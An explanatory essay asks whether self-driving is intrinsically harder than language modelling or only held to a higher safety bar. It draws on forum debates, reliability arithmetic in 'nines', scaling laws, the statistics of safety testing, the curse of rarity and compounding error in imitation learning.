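# Is self-driving harder than language modelling, or only held to a higher safety bar?

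## The question, the two tasks and the rival answers

Self-driving cars and language models both use machine learning, in which developers fit software to examples instead of writing every rule by hand. The software in a self-driving car turns readings from cameras and other sensors into steering, braking and acceleration. A language model continues a piece of text, and companies use such models to build chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT. Engineers began work on self-driving decades before ChatGPT existed, yet the public took up chatbots sooner and in far larger numbers. One possible explanation is that driving is the harder problem for machine learning. Another is that the two problems are about equally hard, but a car has to fail far less often before anyone can let it drive alone.

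ChatGPT is used far more widely than driverless taxis. It has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), and Kantrowitz's *OpenAI* reports a rise of 200 million in 60 days. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sells over 500,000 driverless trips a week, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. The L.A. Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reports that it operates in 15 American cities.

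Self-driving had a long head start. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the first demonstrations date from the 1980s, including a self-driving truck at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986. Karpathy had a faultless ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014, and thought at the time that the problem was close to solved.

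*Humans are very reliable agents* (Vance, 2022), a June post on the discussion forum LessWrong, set out the puzzle. Machine learning had advanced very fast in language and image generation, while Google's thirteen-year-old driving project still had no large-scale service. Vance's explanation was that researchers score their models on average performance, whereas a car's worst-case performance has to match a person's. Vance roughly estimated that human drivers were several orders of magnitude more reliable than a very good model.

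### The LessWrong thread

On 14 November 2022, Linda Linsefors asked the same forum "Why don't we have self driving cars yet?" (the author and date are from LessWrong's index page *Autonomous Vehicles*). ChatGPT came out about two weeks later, so the participants had its predecessor, GPT-3, in mind. Linsefors suggested three possible causes. Regulation might be holding the cars back. Robustness, meaning steady performance in conditions the developers did not foresee, might be very hard for current AI and matter more in a car than elsewhere. Or companies might be using much less computing power on cars than on language and images. Linsefors cared most about robustness, because the answer would affect forecasts of AI in general.

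Few of the replies treated lack of effort as a cause. The user Razied thought that, if anything, more effort was going into driving. Regulation got only slightly more support as an independent cause. Dave Orr argued that the rules demand a high level of safety and that the cars had not reached it because robustness is hard, so the law holds the cars back because the technical problem is unsolved. Another user, Dagon, thought regulation slowed progress somewhat but might help on balance, since rules also limit a company's liability. SailorSteve added two non-engineering causes: people already have good ways of getting around, and they are slow to trust a new technology with their safety.

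That left robustness. Linsefors's wording had combined the claim that robustness is hard for AI with the claim that driving needs more of it.

Razied distinguished the difficulty of the task from the safety bar. A user who gets nonsense from GPT-3 can run it again, but nobody can do that in a moving Tesla. Asked whether this made driving the harder problem, Razied replied that it was not especially harder or easier than language modelling "in some absolute way". Razied said the bar to deployment was higher because mistakes have worse consequences, and that making a language model 99.999% robust to odd failures would be "ridiculously hard" too. Razied qualified this claim of parity by allowing for some differences in the task itself. A car meets a great many unique situations, it must react within a strict time limit, and it carries limited computing hardware, so a company cannot improve its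 system by using larger models as easily as a chatbot company can.

Others attribute more of the difficulty to driving itself. A driver can follow a known route on habit while thinking about something else, then give the road full attention at the first hint of danger. In jacob_cannell's account, the self-driving systems of 2022 had something like the habit but lacked that attention. Some rare situations require a chain of reasoning about what a person or an animal will do next, so handling them might be "AGI-complete", meaning that only artificial general intelligence (AGI), software with the full breadth of human intellectual ability, could do it. jacob_cannell also cited the enormous consequences of failure, and so held both that driving is harder and that it faces a higher safety bar.

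The user Chinese Room argued that the difficulty of self-driving depends on the sensors. Driving safely with cheap cameras might need AGI, because the software has to guess what other drivers intend and what incomplete road markings are meant to show. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, might let engineers rely on conventional control methods whose safety they already know how to analyse, but it was expensive and worked less well in bad weather. On this argument, a company can make self-driving easier by spending more on each car, so the task has no fixed difficulty.

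Dagon called robustness the primary issue, including robustness in the physical world, where operations are "VASTLY harder". A car needs costly sensors and maintenance, is exposed to thieves and vandals, and cannot easily share a distant data centre with thousands of other cars when it must react at once. Raemon reported that someone at a self-driving company had said developers needed separate training data for each unusual case. Data from ordinary traffic might train a car to brake properly there, but not to distinguish a school bus from other vehicles or account for the effects of snow on a road.

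*Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* (kraemahz, 2022), posted four days before Linsefors's question, made a fuller case for the general-intelligence view. kraemahz argued that existing methods could handle following a lane and avoiding obstacles, but that on unrestricted roads the car must also predict how other people will respond to it. Some of them might box the car in, throw paint at its cameras or pose as road workers to rob it. The replies considerably weakened this argument. ChristianKl observed that a car needs to make only the kinds of decision that people make in a few seconds, which excludes much of what general intelligence covers. quanticle doubted that human drivers handle such attacks well either, and thought the solution was to have the car copy how people actually drive, which differs from the written rules.

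Some people have the opposite intuition, that driving should be the easier task, because most adults learn it and many find it dull. The Effective Altruism Forum post *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?*, whose comments date from December 2023, treats driving as a narrow domain that AI should have mastered well before becoming general. The post also rates several reasons why this might be mistaken. It rates the limit on computing hardware inside the car as the most plausible. It considers it highly plausible that driving is close to an AGI-level problem, and fairly implausible that driving data is scarce, given how much Tesla collects. Karpathy partly leaned towards the same intuition when he told Patel that general software engineering is in some ways "a much harder problem", because driving is only one of the thousands of things that people do. But he also said that a special-purpose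 task may be harder to build for, because the ability does not emerge from a more general system that developers are already training at scale.

### What a language model learns, and what its users want

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers train it on existing text and adjust it so that the token that really came next receives a higher probability. For a text of T tokens the score is the average loss

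loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all earlier tokens),

where the sum runs over every position t. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss cannot fall to zero on ordinary prose, because most sentences could continue in several ways and no model can be certain which one the writer chose.

People who use a chatbot do not see this number. They want a correct answer, or an agent (a language model that operates software on the user's behalf) that books the right flight. Developers turn the model into such a product by training it further on instructions and connecting it to search engines and other tools. A model can predict text well on average and still fail the user. In a long contract, one wrong digit in the price hardly changes the average loss but may ruin the contract. So "language modelling" in the strict sense means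 the prediction task, which is distinct from a language-model product and its failure rate. Razied's remark about 99.999% robustness concerns products.

### What the software in a car does

Engineers usually divide driving into four jobs. Suppose a cyclist is riding towards a parked van. Perception detects the cyclist, the van and the edges of the lane, and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction works out that the cyclist will probably swing out to pass the van. Planning chooses a response, perhaps to slow down and stay behind. Control converts the chosen path into steering and braking commands, and the cycle repeats many times a second. Some developers build a separate module for each job. Others train one network end to end, from sensor readings to a driving path or command. Vance noted that the systems of 2022 used a mix of models inside a larger framework, unlike GPT-3, which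 developers trained as a single model.

There are two ways to test driving software, and the difference matters for any comparison with text. An open-loop test replays a recorded drive, which stays the same whatever the software does, and compares the software's proposed path with what the human driver did. In a closed-loop test, in a simulator or on a road, the car's own actions change what it meets next. If it drifts slightly to the right, its next camera image comes from a position that a careful human driver would rarely occupy, and errors can build on one another. The car can also recover from errors, since, as a reader of Vance pointed out, a driver can correct most wrong decisions with the next one.

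Next-token loss is an open-loop score, since the model always receives the true preceding text. A chatbot writing a long answer and an agent editing files both run in a closed loop, because each new output depends on what they have already produced. Comparing a language model's loss with a car's record on real streets would be an unfair way to compare the two tasks.

### Who is responsible, and where the car may go

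In supervised driving, the software drives while a person in the car watches the road and takes over when necessary. In driverless operation, nobody in the car is responsible for driving. Driverless services may still use remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere send suggestions or instructions when the software cannot determine what to do. Communications of the ACM describes full autonomy as driving on public roads with no active monitoring or input from a human driver. The industry grades automation from level 0 to level 5, and a person must supervise throughout at levels 0 to 2.

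The operational design domain is the set of places, speeds and weather conditions in which a system may work. One car's domain might be the mapped streets of a single district, below 40 miles an hour and without snow. Level 5, the top of the scale, requires a car to drive wherever and whenever a typical person could. A narrow domain removes many of the situations in the long tail, which are each rare but together common. If there are 10,000 kinds of odd event and each happens once in a million miles, a car meets one of them every 100 miles on average. Cutting the domain in half may remove far more or far less than half of the tail, depending on which streets developers drop, so a failure rate means little unless the domain is reported with it.

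### Nines and scaling laws

Engineers count reliability in nines. A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, so each extra nine divides the failure rate by ten. Razied's 99.999% is five nines. The count depends on whether success is measured per step or per task. If an agent succeeds at each step 99.9% of the time, and any failed step fails the task, it will complete a task of 100 independent steps about 90% of the time (0.999 to the power of 100), so three nines per step become about one nine per task. Likewise, a car has more nines per mile than per trip.

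A taxi must also do more than meet a safety bar, the failure rate that a system must stay below before people may use it without a human check. PeterMcCluskey suggested in the LessWrong thread that some cars of 2022 might be safe enough if their makers made them so cautious that they were annoyingly slow 2% of the time, but that they would then be too unreliable at reaching a destination to compete. A car could avoid causing crashes by staying parked, so the failures that matter commercially also include trips that end in the wrong place or are never completed.

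A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. It often has the form L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the error, N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that would remain even if N and D grew without limit. Training takes more computation as N and D increase. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the error falls, so a task with smaller exponents needs a larger increase in resources for the same proportional reduction in the error above E.

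### Three meanings of "harder"

Let C(ε) be the data, computing power and engineering needed to reduce a task's failure rate to ε. Each task has its own curve, and people who call driving harder may be comparing the two curves at different values of ε.

The comparison at the same ε is about intrinsic difficulty. If 99.9% reliability takes more effort in driving than in language, driving is intrinsically harder at that level, whatever level society demands. But one failure in a thousand miles is not obviously equivalent to one in a thousand answers, and there is no neutral way to convert between them. Comparing how fast the tasks improve partly avoids this problem. Converting a small failure rate from miles to hours multiplies it by a constant, which changes how many nines the system has but not how much effort the next tenfold cut takes. Evidence on how fast each task improves is therefore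 easier to interpret than evidence on how good each system is. Driving may also be easier than language at the first nine and harder at the fifth, in which case the answer depends on the reliability level.

How hard it is to match people depends on how often they fail, which differs between the tasks. Learner drivers already have years of practice at seeing, moving and guessing other people's intentions, and streets are designed around human abilities, but hardly anyone practises assigning probabilities to the next token. The difficulty for a chatbot also depends on whom it is compared with, which might be an average person or a specialist lawyer. For a car, it depends on where the car has to drive, since "as good as a human driver" on a few mapped streets is a much smaller claim than Level 5.

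Another kind of difficulty is reaching deployment, where each task has to meet its own safety bar and cover its costs. This includes expenses and requirements that a learning curve doesn't measure, such as vehicles, maintenance, insurance and permission to operate. Patel suggested to Karpathy that another session with a language model costs far less than another car, and Karpathy agreed that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". Difficulty in this sense also depends on how a system is used, as well as on whether it is physical or digital. Karpathy said in the same conversation that production software is like self-driving in that failures can do great harm, since a coding mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people.

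The slow arrival of driverless cars does not by itself show that driving is intrinsically harder than language modelling. Under Karpathy's "march of nines", each added nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, takes a constant amount of work. If a nine takes one unit of work in both fields, and a chatbot needs two nines while a car needs seven (all figures here are invented), the totals are two units and seven. If both products need only two nines, but each nine of driving takes three and a half units, the totals are the same, so finishing dates alone cannot distinguish a higher safety bar from a harder task.

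Much of the disagreement in the thread comes from this. Razied makes a claim about intrinsic difficulty ("in some absolute way"), while the sensors and vandals Dagon mentions are mostly obstacles to deployment, so both could be right. kraemahz asks what it would take to match people on unrestricted roads. A company would have to meet that standard to replace every driver, but not to run taxis in one district. Razied's view does conflict with that of the users who suspect that rare cases need general intelligence. If they are right, the later nines of reliability would be harder to reach in driving than in most uses of language, even if the safety bar were the same.

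The table shows what each view predicts when held on its own, though some people hold a mixture of the two, as jacob_cannell did. In one row, the prediction of the view that driving is harder depends on why driving is thought to be harder.

| Where to look | If only the safety bar differs | If driving is the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at equal error rates | Each further tenfold cut in failures takes similar data, computing power and engineering in both fields | Driving takes more, perhaps increasingly so as failures become rarer |
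| Driving at a lower bar, for example with a person supervising | Useful products arrive early and spread widely, much as chatbots did | The software lags even here and needs frequent correction |
| Language at a higher bar, for example an agent whose mistakes are costly and unchecked | Progress slows, and deployment takes years of work on rare failures, as with cars | Language products gain the extra nines faster than cars did |
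| Better general models in cars | Some help, but the last nines remain slow to gain | A large gain if rare cases need general reasoning; little if the obstacle is sensors, onboard hardware or operations |
| Failures that remain | Rare, scattered errors in unfamiliar cases, similar in both fields under equally strict counting | Errors particular to the road, such as misjudged intentions, late reactions and sensors that fail in bad weather |

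## How high the bar for driving is and how much it can explain

A higher safety bar can explain why driverless cars arrived late only if the bar is high enough, and progress towards it slow enough, to account for the extra years. Vance's 2022 post *Humans are very reliable agents* roughly estimates how high the bar is, and comments on the post give several good reasons to doubt the estimate.

### Vance's estimate

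Americans drive about 100 million miles for each road death. Vance assumed that a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, which at 30 miles an hour is one every 1.2 seconds. That gives 100 million × 100 = 10 billion decisions for each fatal error, a success rate of 99.99999999%, or ten nines. The post mistakenly prints the percentage with eleven nines, which would mean one fatal error in 100 billion decisions, but correctly gives the ratio as one in 10 billion.

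Vance compared this with a text-generation model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which had reached about 99.997% reliability in work on worst-case behaviour, or three failures in 100,000. The human failure rate of 10^−10 is 300,000 times lower, a lead of about five and a half nines, which Vance rounded to five. The gap is seven nines for the best models on MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits, where accuracy stops at around 99.9%. A reader, gwern, objected that 99.9% on MNIST is effectively perfect, because some of the images are mislabelled or too ambiguous to classify. Vance answered that 99.9% is close enough to perfect for some jobs but not nearly enough for operating heavy machinery, and that researchers have designed most of their models and tests for the less demanding jobs.

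The bar for speech can be almost as high. McDonald's serves 70 million people a day, and Vance supposed that a story about an employee shouting racial slurs at a customer makes the news about once a year. If reporters cover a tenth of such incidents, about ten happen a year among 25 billion customers, or one in 2.5 billion. A language model that took orders as inoffensively as the staff do would need more than nine nines per customer. Vance had worked on AI for the company's drive-throughs, where the language model could not generate any text and every line of dialogue needed approval in advance. A company that holds a language model to such a bar may have to give up most of what the model can do.

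### What the commenters disputed

A reader, ArthurB, denied that a driver makes 100 life-or-death decisions a mile, and pointed out that the next decision can correct most wrong ones. This could change the estimate a great deal. If a death requires three wrong decisions in a row and the errors are independent, a driver who errs with probability p makes a fatal run of errors with probability of about p³. Setting p³ = 10^−10 gives a p of roughly 1 in 2,000, so an accuracy of 99.95% per decision would be enough to match people. If a death requires five errors in a row, an accuracy of 99% would be enough.

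Software gains less from this than the arithmetic suggests, because its errors are not independent. A network that misses a pedestrian in one camera image may well miss the same pedestrian in the next. Liu and Feng (2024), transport engineers who study the testing of driverless cars, note in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that several misclassified images in a row can be dangerous, though a single one may matter little.

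Ivan Vendrov thought it unfair to compare accuracy at classifying things with accuracy at avoiding catastrophe. With less than a second to look, people may be worse than neural networks at recognising what is in a scene. They drive safely because they act cautiously, slowing down when they see something puzzling ahead. Vendrov guessed that existing networks could reach six or seven nines on MNIST if they could answer "I don't know" for the most confusing 0.2% of digits. Ash Gray doubted that networks could recognise their own uncertainty so well. After Vendrov pointed to methods for calibrating a network's confidence, Gray accepted the claim for MNIST but not for more complicated tasks, each of which might need a lot of engineering. In a car, "I don't know" means braking or pulling over, which delays the passenger and is not always safe.

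RedMan pointed out that the people who design roads and vehicles deserve some credit for the human record. Another commenter, romeostevensit, gave the example of joysticks, which let test drivers steer more precisely than a wheel did but led to more crashes, because drivers could more easily give an extreme input by accident. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, gives some idea of the size of the effect. The death rate fell from 3.35 per 100 million miles in 1975 to 1.19 in 2024, a factor of 2.8, or a little under half a nine. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, attributes much of the fall between 1994 and 2013 to better vehicle design. Driverless cars use the same roads and similar bodywork, so they benefit too, but perhaps not equally, because, as dadadarren observed,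 people have arranged everyday tasks around human mistakes, which differ from the mistakes software makes.

ArthurB also complained that the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or texting, and thought that a self-driving car should have to match a rested, attentive driver. Douglas_Knight replied that the average is the right comparison if robots replace everyone, but that until then the cars should be compared with the drivers they actually replace. Those might be taxi drivers, who are probably sober, or drunk and tired people who would take a taxi if it were cheaper.

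The dispute matters less than it seems to. According to NHTSA, 30% of road deaths in 2024 occurred in crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver. Leaving out those deaths while keeping all the miles lowers the rate from 1.19 to 0.83, a change of about a sixth of a nine. Leaving out every speeding-related death as well, and assuming no crash involved both alcohol and speeding, cuts the rate by a factor of 2.4 in total, or only 0.4 nines. By contrast, allowing for correctable errors could lower the accuracy needed per decision by six nines or more.

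### Crashes and injuries in place of deaths

Deaths may also be the wrong events to count. Shmi suggested that people probably make many more small errors, such as drifting into another lane, than software does, but have fewer spectacular crashes. If so, a self-driving car could match people on minor collisions and still cause more deaths.

Counting other events gives very different figures for the same drivers. NHTSA counted 39,254 deaths, 2.42 million injured people and 6.18 million police-reported crashes in 2024, over 3,294 billion miles. The National Safety Council (NSC) estimates that there were 13.1 million crashes, including unreported ones, involving 23.3 million drivers. The table divides the miles by each count and converts the results into nines, using Vance's 100 decisions a mile and an assumed trip of ten miles.

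| What counts as a failure | Miles per failure | Nines per decision | Nines per mile | Nines per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A death | 84 million | 9.9 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| An injured person | 1.36 million | 8.1 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| A police-reported crash | 533,000 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| A vehicle's involvement in a police-reported crash | 301,000 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| A vehicle's involvement in any crash | 141,000 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

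The same drivers have anywhere from 4.2 to 9.9 nines, depending on what counts as an attempt and what counts as a failure. That range is wider than the gap Vance found between people and the text model. At 99.997%, the model has 4.5 nines per output. If one output is compared with one trip, and any crash is a failure, the model is slightly more reliable than human drivers. It is arbitrary to compare an output with either a trip or a single driving decision.

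Human drivers' safety record also varies with time and place, though by much less. According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), there were 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles in 2021 and a projected 1.10 in 2025. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. In the first quarter of 2026, the estimated rate was 0.47 in Minnesota and 1.60 in Mississippi, a difference of about half a nine. A car that is safer than the average American driver may therefore be more dangerous than the average driver in the state where it operates.

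Early test cars look much closer to human drivers when judged by crashes. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, which covers reports from September 2014 to March 2017, found one crash per 42,017 miles for autonomous vehicles and about one per 500,000 miles for conventional ones, a roughly twelvefold difference, or about one nine. These figures are only a loose guide to how well the software drove. Trained operators were usually ready to take over, which made the test cars look safer, but the most common collision was a conventional car rear-ending the test car, and most impacts were slight.

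### One mistake in seven years

In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel said that human drivers make one mistake every 400,000 miles or every seven years. The distance is reasonable if "mistake" means a police-reported crash, since it falls between the table's figures of 301,000 and 533,000 miles. People make smaller mistakes far more often.

The seven years do not match the 400,000 miles, because together they imply driving 57,000 miles a year, or more than 150 miles every day. *Quick Facts 2024*, another NHTSA publication, reports 11.54 deaths per 100,000 people and 1.19 per 100 million miles, which works out to about 9,700 miles a year for each resident. At that rate, 400,000 miles takes 41 years. The average driver covers more, because residents include children and others who do not drive, but even someone who drives 15,000 miles a year would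 need 27 years.

Patel used the figure to raise a common objection to the comparison with cars, that a coding agent would be much harder to release if it had to go seven years without a mistake. Karpathy replied that production software has a similar bar. He exempted "vibe coding", in which people let a model write casual programs with little checking, but thought that a catastrophic error in important software would be "very easy" to make. Patel then noted that a coding agent would get through seven years of work much faster than a person. An agent that writes code at 100 times human speed, for example, produces seven years of output in less than four weeks. If it makes catastrophic errors as rarely per line as a careful programmer who makes one every seven years, it will still make one about once a month. On this view, many uses of language models so far have had a low bar, but their use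 in important software has a high one, as driving does.

### What each further nine costs

How many years it takes to meet the safety bar depends on how fast a developer can improve reliability. Karpathy's march of nines assumes that each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, as Vance had assumed in 2022. Karpathy told Patel that during his five years at Tesla, the team went through "maybe three nines or two nines", or about 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine.

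Suppose a chatbot becomes useful at two nines per answer. In the table, human drivers reach 4.7 nines per trip counting police-reported crashes as failures, or 6.9 counting only deaths. To match them, a car needs 2.7 to 4.9 more nines than the chatbot. Gaining those would take four and a half to twelve years at Karpathy's pace, so the higher bar alone could explain a decade's delay. The calculation does not show that the bar did cause the delay, because it applies that pace, which is Tesla's, to both fields. If language models gain a nine in half the time, driving is harder as well as held to a higher bar.

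Scaling laws suggest that the climb may become much more expensive. Leave out the floor E that appears in the usual formula, and let the error be

ε = k × C^(−b),

where C is the computing power used in training, and k and b are constants. To divide the error by ten, a developer has to multiply C by some number m for which m^(−b) = 1/10. Solving for m gives 10^(1/b). If b = 0.5, each nine takes 100 times as much computing as the one before, and three nines take a million times as much. If b = 0.1, each nine takes 10 billion times as much, and three nines take 10^30 times as much.

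If a company increases its computing tenfold every two years (again an invented figure), each nine takes four years when b = 0.5 and twenty years when b = 0.1. The 2.7 to 4.9 extra nines in the example would then take 11 to 20 years when b = 0.5 and 54 to 98 years when b = 0.1.

If b = 0.5, the higher safety bar is more than enough to explain a decade's delay. If b = 0.1, the predicted delay is too long: scaling alone would not produce a driverless taxi for most of a century, yet Waymo already runs them. If the exponent really is that small, developers must have improved reliability in other ways, such as using better sensors or a narrower operational design domain. Average prediction error and crashes could also fall at different rates, so an exponent measured for one may not apply to the other.

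A steady march of nines is compatible with a power law if computing power grows by the same factor every year. Each nine then takes as long as the last, even though it requires far more computing power. An engineer on such a project might well feel that each nine took the same amount of work.

A power law also makes it harder to say how much of the delay is due to the bar. Gaining n nines takes n/b tenfold increases in computing, so doubling the number of nines has the same effect as halving the exponent b. A high bar therefore magnifies even a small difference in intrinsic difficulty. Five nines take 10^10 times the computing at b = 0.5 and 10^12.5 times at b = 0.4, a difference of about 300-fold. For two nines, the difference is only 10-fold. If the floor E is higher than the error rate the bar allows, no amount of computing will be enough.

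### Proving that a car has met the bar

A self-driving car could be as safe as a human driver without anyone being able to show it. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety, and their simplest result follows from the statistical rule of three.

If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles with no death is (1 − F)^n, which is very close to e^(−Fn) when F is small. To claim with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is below F, the test has to be long enough that a car with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of finishing without a death. Setting e^(−Fn) = 0.05 gives Fn = ln 20, or almost exactly 3, so n = 3/F. Human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, the year Kalra and Paddock used, so a car would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10^−8) = 275 million miles without a death to show that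 its rate is lower. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurs during the test, the same method requires about 435 million miles.

Those cases require the fewest miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human rate, requires about 96 deaths and therefore 8.8 billion miles. If the cars really are 20% safer than people, Kalra and Paddock estimate that an 80% chance of detecting this at 95% confidence requires 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. If the cars are only 5% safer, it requires 215 billion miles. Testing the crash rate takes far fewer miles because crashes are more common than deaths. Driving 1.6 million miles without a crash would show that the cars crash no more often than people, and 65 million miles would usually detect a 20% improvement.

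Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015, so none of this was within reach at the time. A large commercial service has a better chance. If Waymo's 500,000 trips a week average five miles (an assumed length), its cars cover 275 million miles with passengers in a little over two years, though 8.8 billion would still take almost 70. But Waymo could reach that scale only after people had allowed its cars on the road without such proof. Kalra and Paddock expected something like this, and recommended pilot schemes and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

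The rule of three applies to language models as well. A developer needs about 3,000 consecutive acceptable answers to claim 99.9% reliability, and 300,000 to claim 99.999%. Even a perfect score on the 10,000 test images in MNIST would support a claim of only 99.97%. In any field, demonstrating each additional nine takes ten times as many trials, however easily the developers achieved it. The number of trials needed therefore depends on how high the bar is, not on how hard the task is, although asking a chatbot a question costs much less than sending a car on a journey.

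The argument assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same throughout the test, and that mileage is the only evidence. The safety engineer Lorenzo Strigini identified both assumptions in a mailing-list discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, and he thought RAND's conclusion was right under them. The first makes testing harder for developers, because a major software update strictly means restarting the mileage count. Developers can avoid the second by looking for other evidence.

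Simulation is another source of evidence. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) argues that nobody can formally verify that a car always behaves correctly, because correctness has too many exceptions. A car might run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it, and whether that is correct depends on how much it endangers other people. The paper instead proposes a continuous measure of danger, such as the shortest time to collision during a simulated drive, and estimates how often the measure would fall below a threshold in ordinary traffic, so near misses also count as evidence. The usual way to speed up such estimates is importance sampling, in which the simulator produces dangerous situations more often than they really occur and then corrects for the difference. Liu and Feng warn that this becomes very inefficient in complex scenes,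 so many methods can handle only short episodes with few moving objects. Inaccurate simulated road users can also make a car seem safer or more dangerous than it is.

### The curse of rarity

Rare failures make a car harder to improve as well as harder to test. Liu and Feng (2022) named this problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. Most data from ordinary driving contains almost no information about dangerous events, and a car meets fewer of them as it gets safer.

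Their mathematical version concerns how a neural network learns. At each training step, the program takes a batch of examples, calculates how small changes to the network's settings would affect its score on each one, and averages the results to decide how to adjust the settings. This average is an estimate of the gradient. Liu and Feng divide the examples into safety-critical and ordinary ones, and assume that the ordinary ones contribute zero to the gradient on average, though each still adds noise. If a fraction ρ of the examples is safety-critical, the variance of the estimate is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the program ignored the ordinary examples. When one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times greater, and batches would have to be larger by the same factor to give an equally precise estimate. Existing methods for training on unbalanced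 data usually cope with ratios below a thousand.

As a fleet gets safer, its engineers have fewer failures to study. A fleet that drives a million miles a week has 1,000 failures a week at one per 1,000 miles, but only one every ten weeks at one per 10 million miles. If engineers need the same number of failures to gain each nine, each nine requires ten times the mileage of the one before. This conflicts with Karpathy's claim that each nine takes the same amount of work, unless the fleet grows tenfold each time or engineers find failures outside ordinary driving. A fleet as safe as human drivers would cover about 100 million miles for each death, and Liu and Feng note that some commentators want driverless cars to be 2 to 100 times safer than people. That would add 0.3 to 2 nines to the bar.

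The theorem probably overstates the problem for a network that already drives well. Its key assumption is that the size of an example's effect on the gradient does not depend on whether the example is dangerous. Liu and Feng say this is most nearly true at the start of training, when the network's settings are random, and that they assume it mainly to simplify the theory. Once a network handles ordinary traffic correctly, ordinary examples should produce small corrections and therefore less noise.

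Developers can also select the data. Liu and Feng propose training only on the critical moments, which greatly reduced the variance in their earlier work on testing cars. Deciding which moments are critical is difficult. According to the 2022 paper, crashes are not enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing, and much of the recording before a crash may contain nothing dangerous. Tesla has proposed finding critical moments by running its software in the background while a person drives and looking for places where its decisions differ from the driver's. Liu and Feng also suggest preventing dangerous events by driving defensively or by placing sensors along the road, although the extra information from roadside sensors takes time to process and can make decisions worse. Their other suggestion is to build software that reasons better about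 situations that are new to it, perhaps with the help of language models.

Human drivers are the best evidence that this last approach can work. People typically learn to drive in less than 100 hours. Someone who drives 9,700 miles a year for 60 years covers about 580,000 miles, less than 1% of the distance Americans drive, on average, per road death. Almost every safe driver became safe without learning from a fatal crash of their own. So the curse affects systems that must learn safety from their own failures. A driver who already understands what a lorry or a child is likely to do needs those failures much less.

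Liu and Feng expect the curse wherever failures are rare and serious, including in medical diagnosis and aircraft collision avoidance, so it is consistent with the view that cars have been slower only because of their higher safety bar. It also shows how the bar can prolong a delay by leaving developers with less data. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users sends just one message a week, a fault that occurs once in a million messages turns up 1,200 times a week, and OpenAI can correct the ones it notices. At 500,000 trips a week, Waymo would meet a fault that occurs once in a million trips about once every two weeks. A chatbot company can release an unreliable product and learn from how the public uses it, but a driverless-taxi company has to remove most of the serious faults before it has many passengers.

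## Reasons driving might be harder at any bar

Driving might be harder to learn than language even if crashes were harmless and companies could release unreliable driverless taxis as freely as unreliable chatbots. A car's mistakes change the situations it faces next, its training data is expensive to collect, and it has to act on time with an incomplete view of the road. There are replies to each of these arguments, and some features of driving should make it the easier task.

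### Compounding error

Many driving systems learn by imitation. Engineers record a skilled driver and train a network to reproduce the driver's action in each recorded situation. The recordings cover only the situations the driver got into, so a mistake can put the car in a situation the network wasn't trained on, where another mistake is more likely.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate their bound, and a short argument is enough to derive it. A drive lasts T steps, and each bad step costs at most 1. Let e_i be the chance that the policy would choose wrongly at step i if the expert had driven up to that point, and let e be the average of these chances, which is the error rate that an open-loop test measures. Until its first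 mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step i is at most e_i. Now assume the worst, that every later step is bad too. A first mistake at step i then costs T − i + 1, which is never more than T, so

expected extra cost ≤ Σ e_i × (T − i + 1) ≤ T × Σ e_i = T × Te = eT².

Doubling the length of the drive can therefore quadruple the loss.

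The loss grows more slowly if drivers can recover from mistakes. If the expert takes over immediately after a wrong action, that action adds at most some amount u to the total cost. Suppose the policy drives one step further on each trip before the expert finishes it. Each extra step then adds at most u times the chance that the policy chooses wrongly at that step. Over T steps, the extra cost is at most uTe, where e is the policy's error rate in the situations it gets itself into, which recordings of the expert do not reveal. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the drive, u is about as large as T, and the loss is quadratic again.

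Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a training method that reduces the error rate in those situations. Engineers train a first policy on the expert's recordings, then let it drive. The expert labels every situation the policy reaches with the action they would have taken. The engineers train a new policy on the old and new examples together, and repeat the process. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of no more than uTe plus a constant. Here e is now the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve over all the situations visited.

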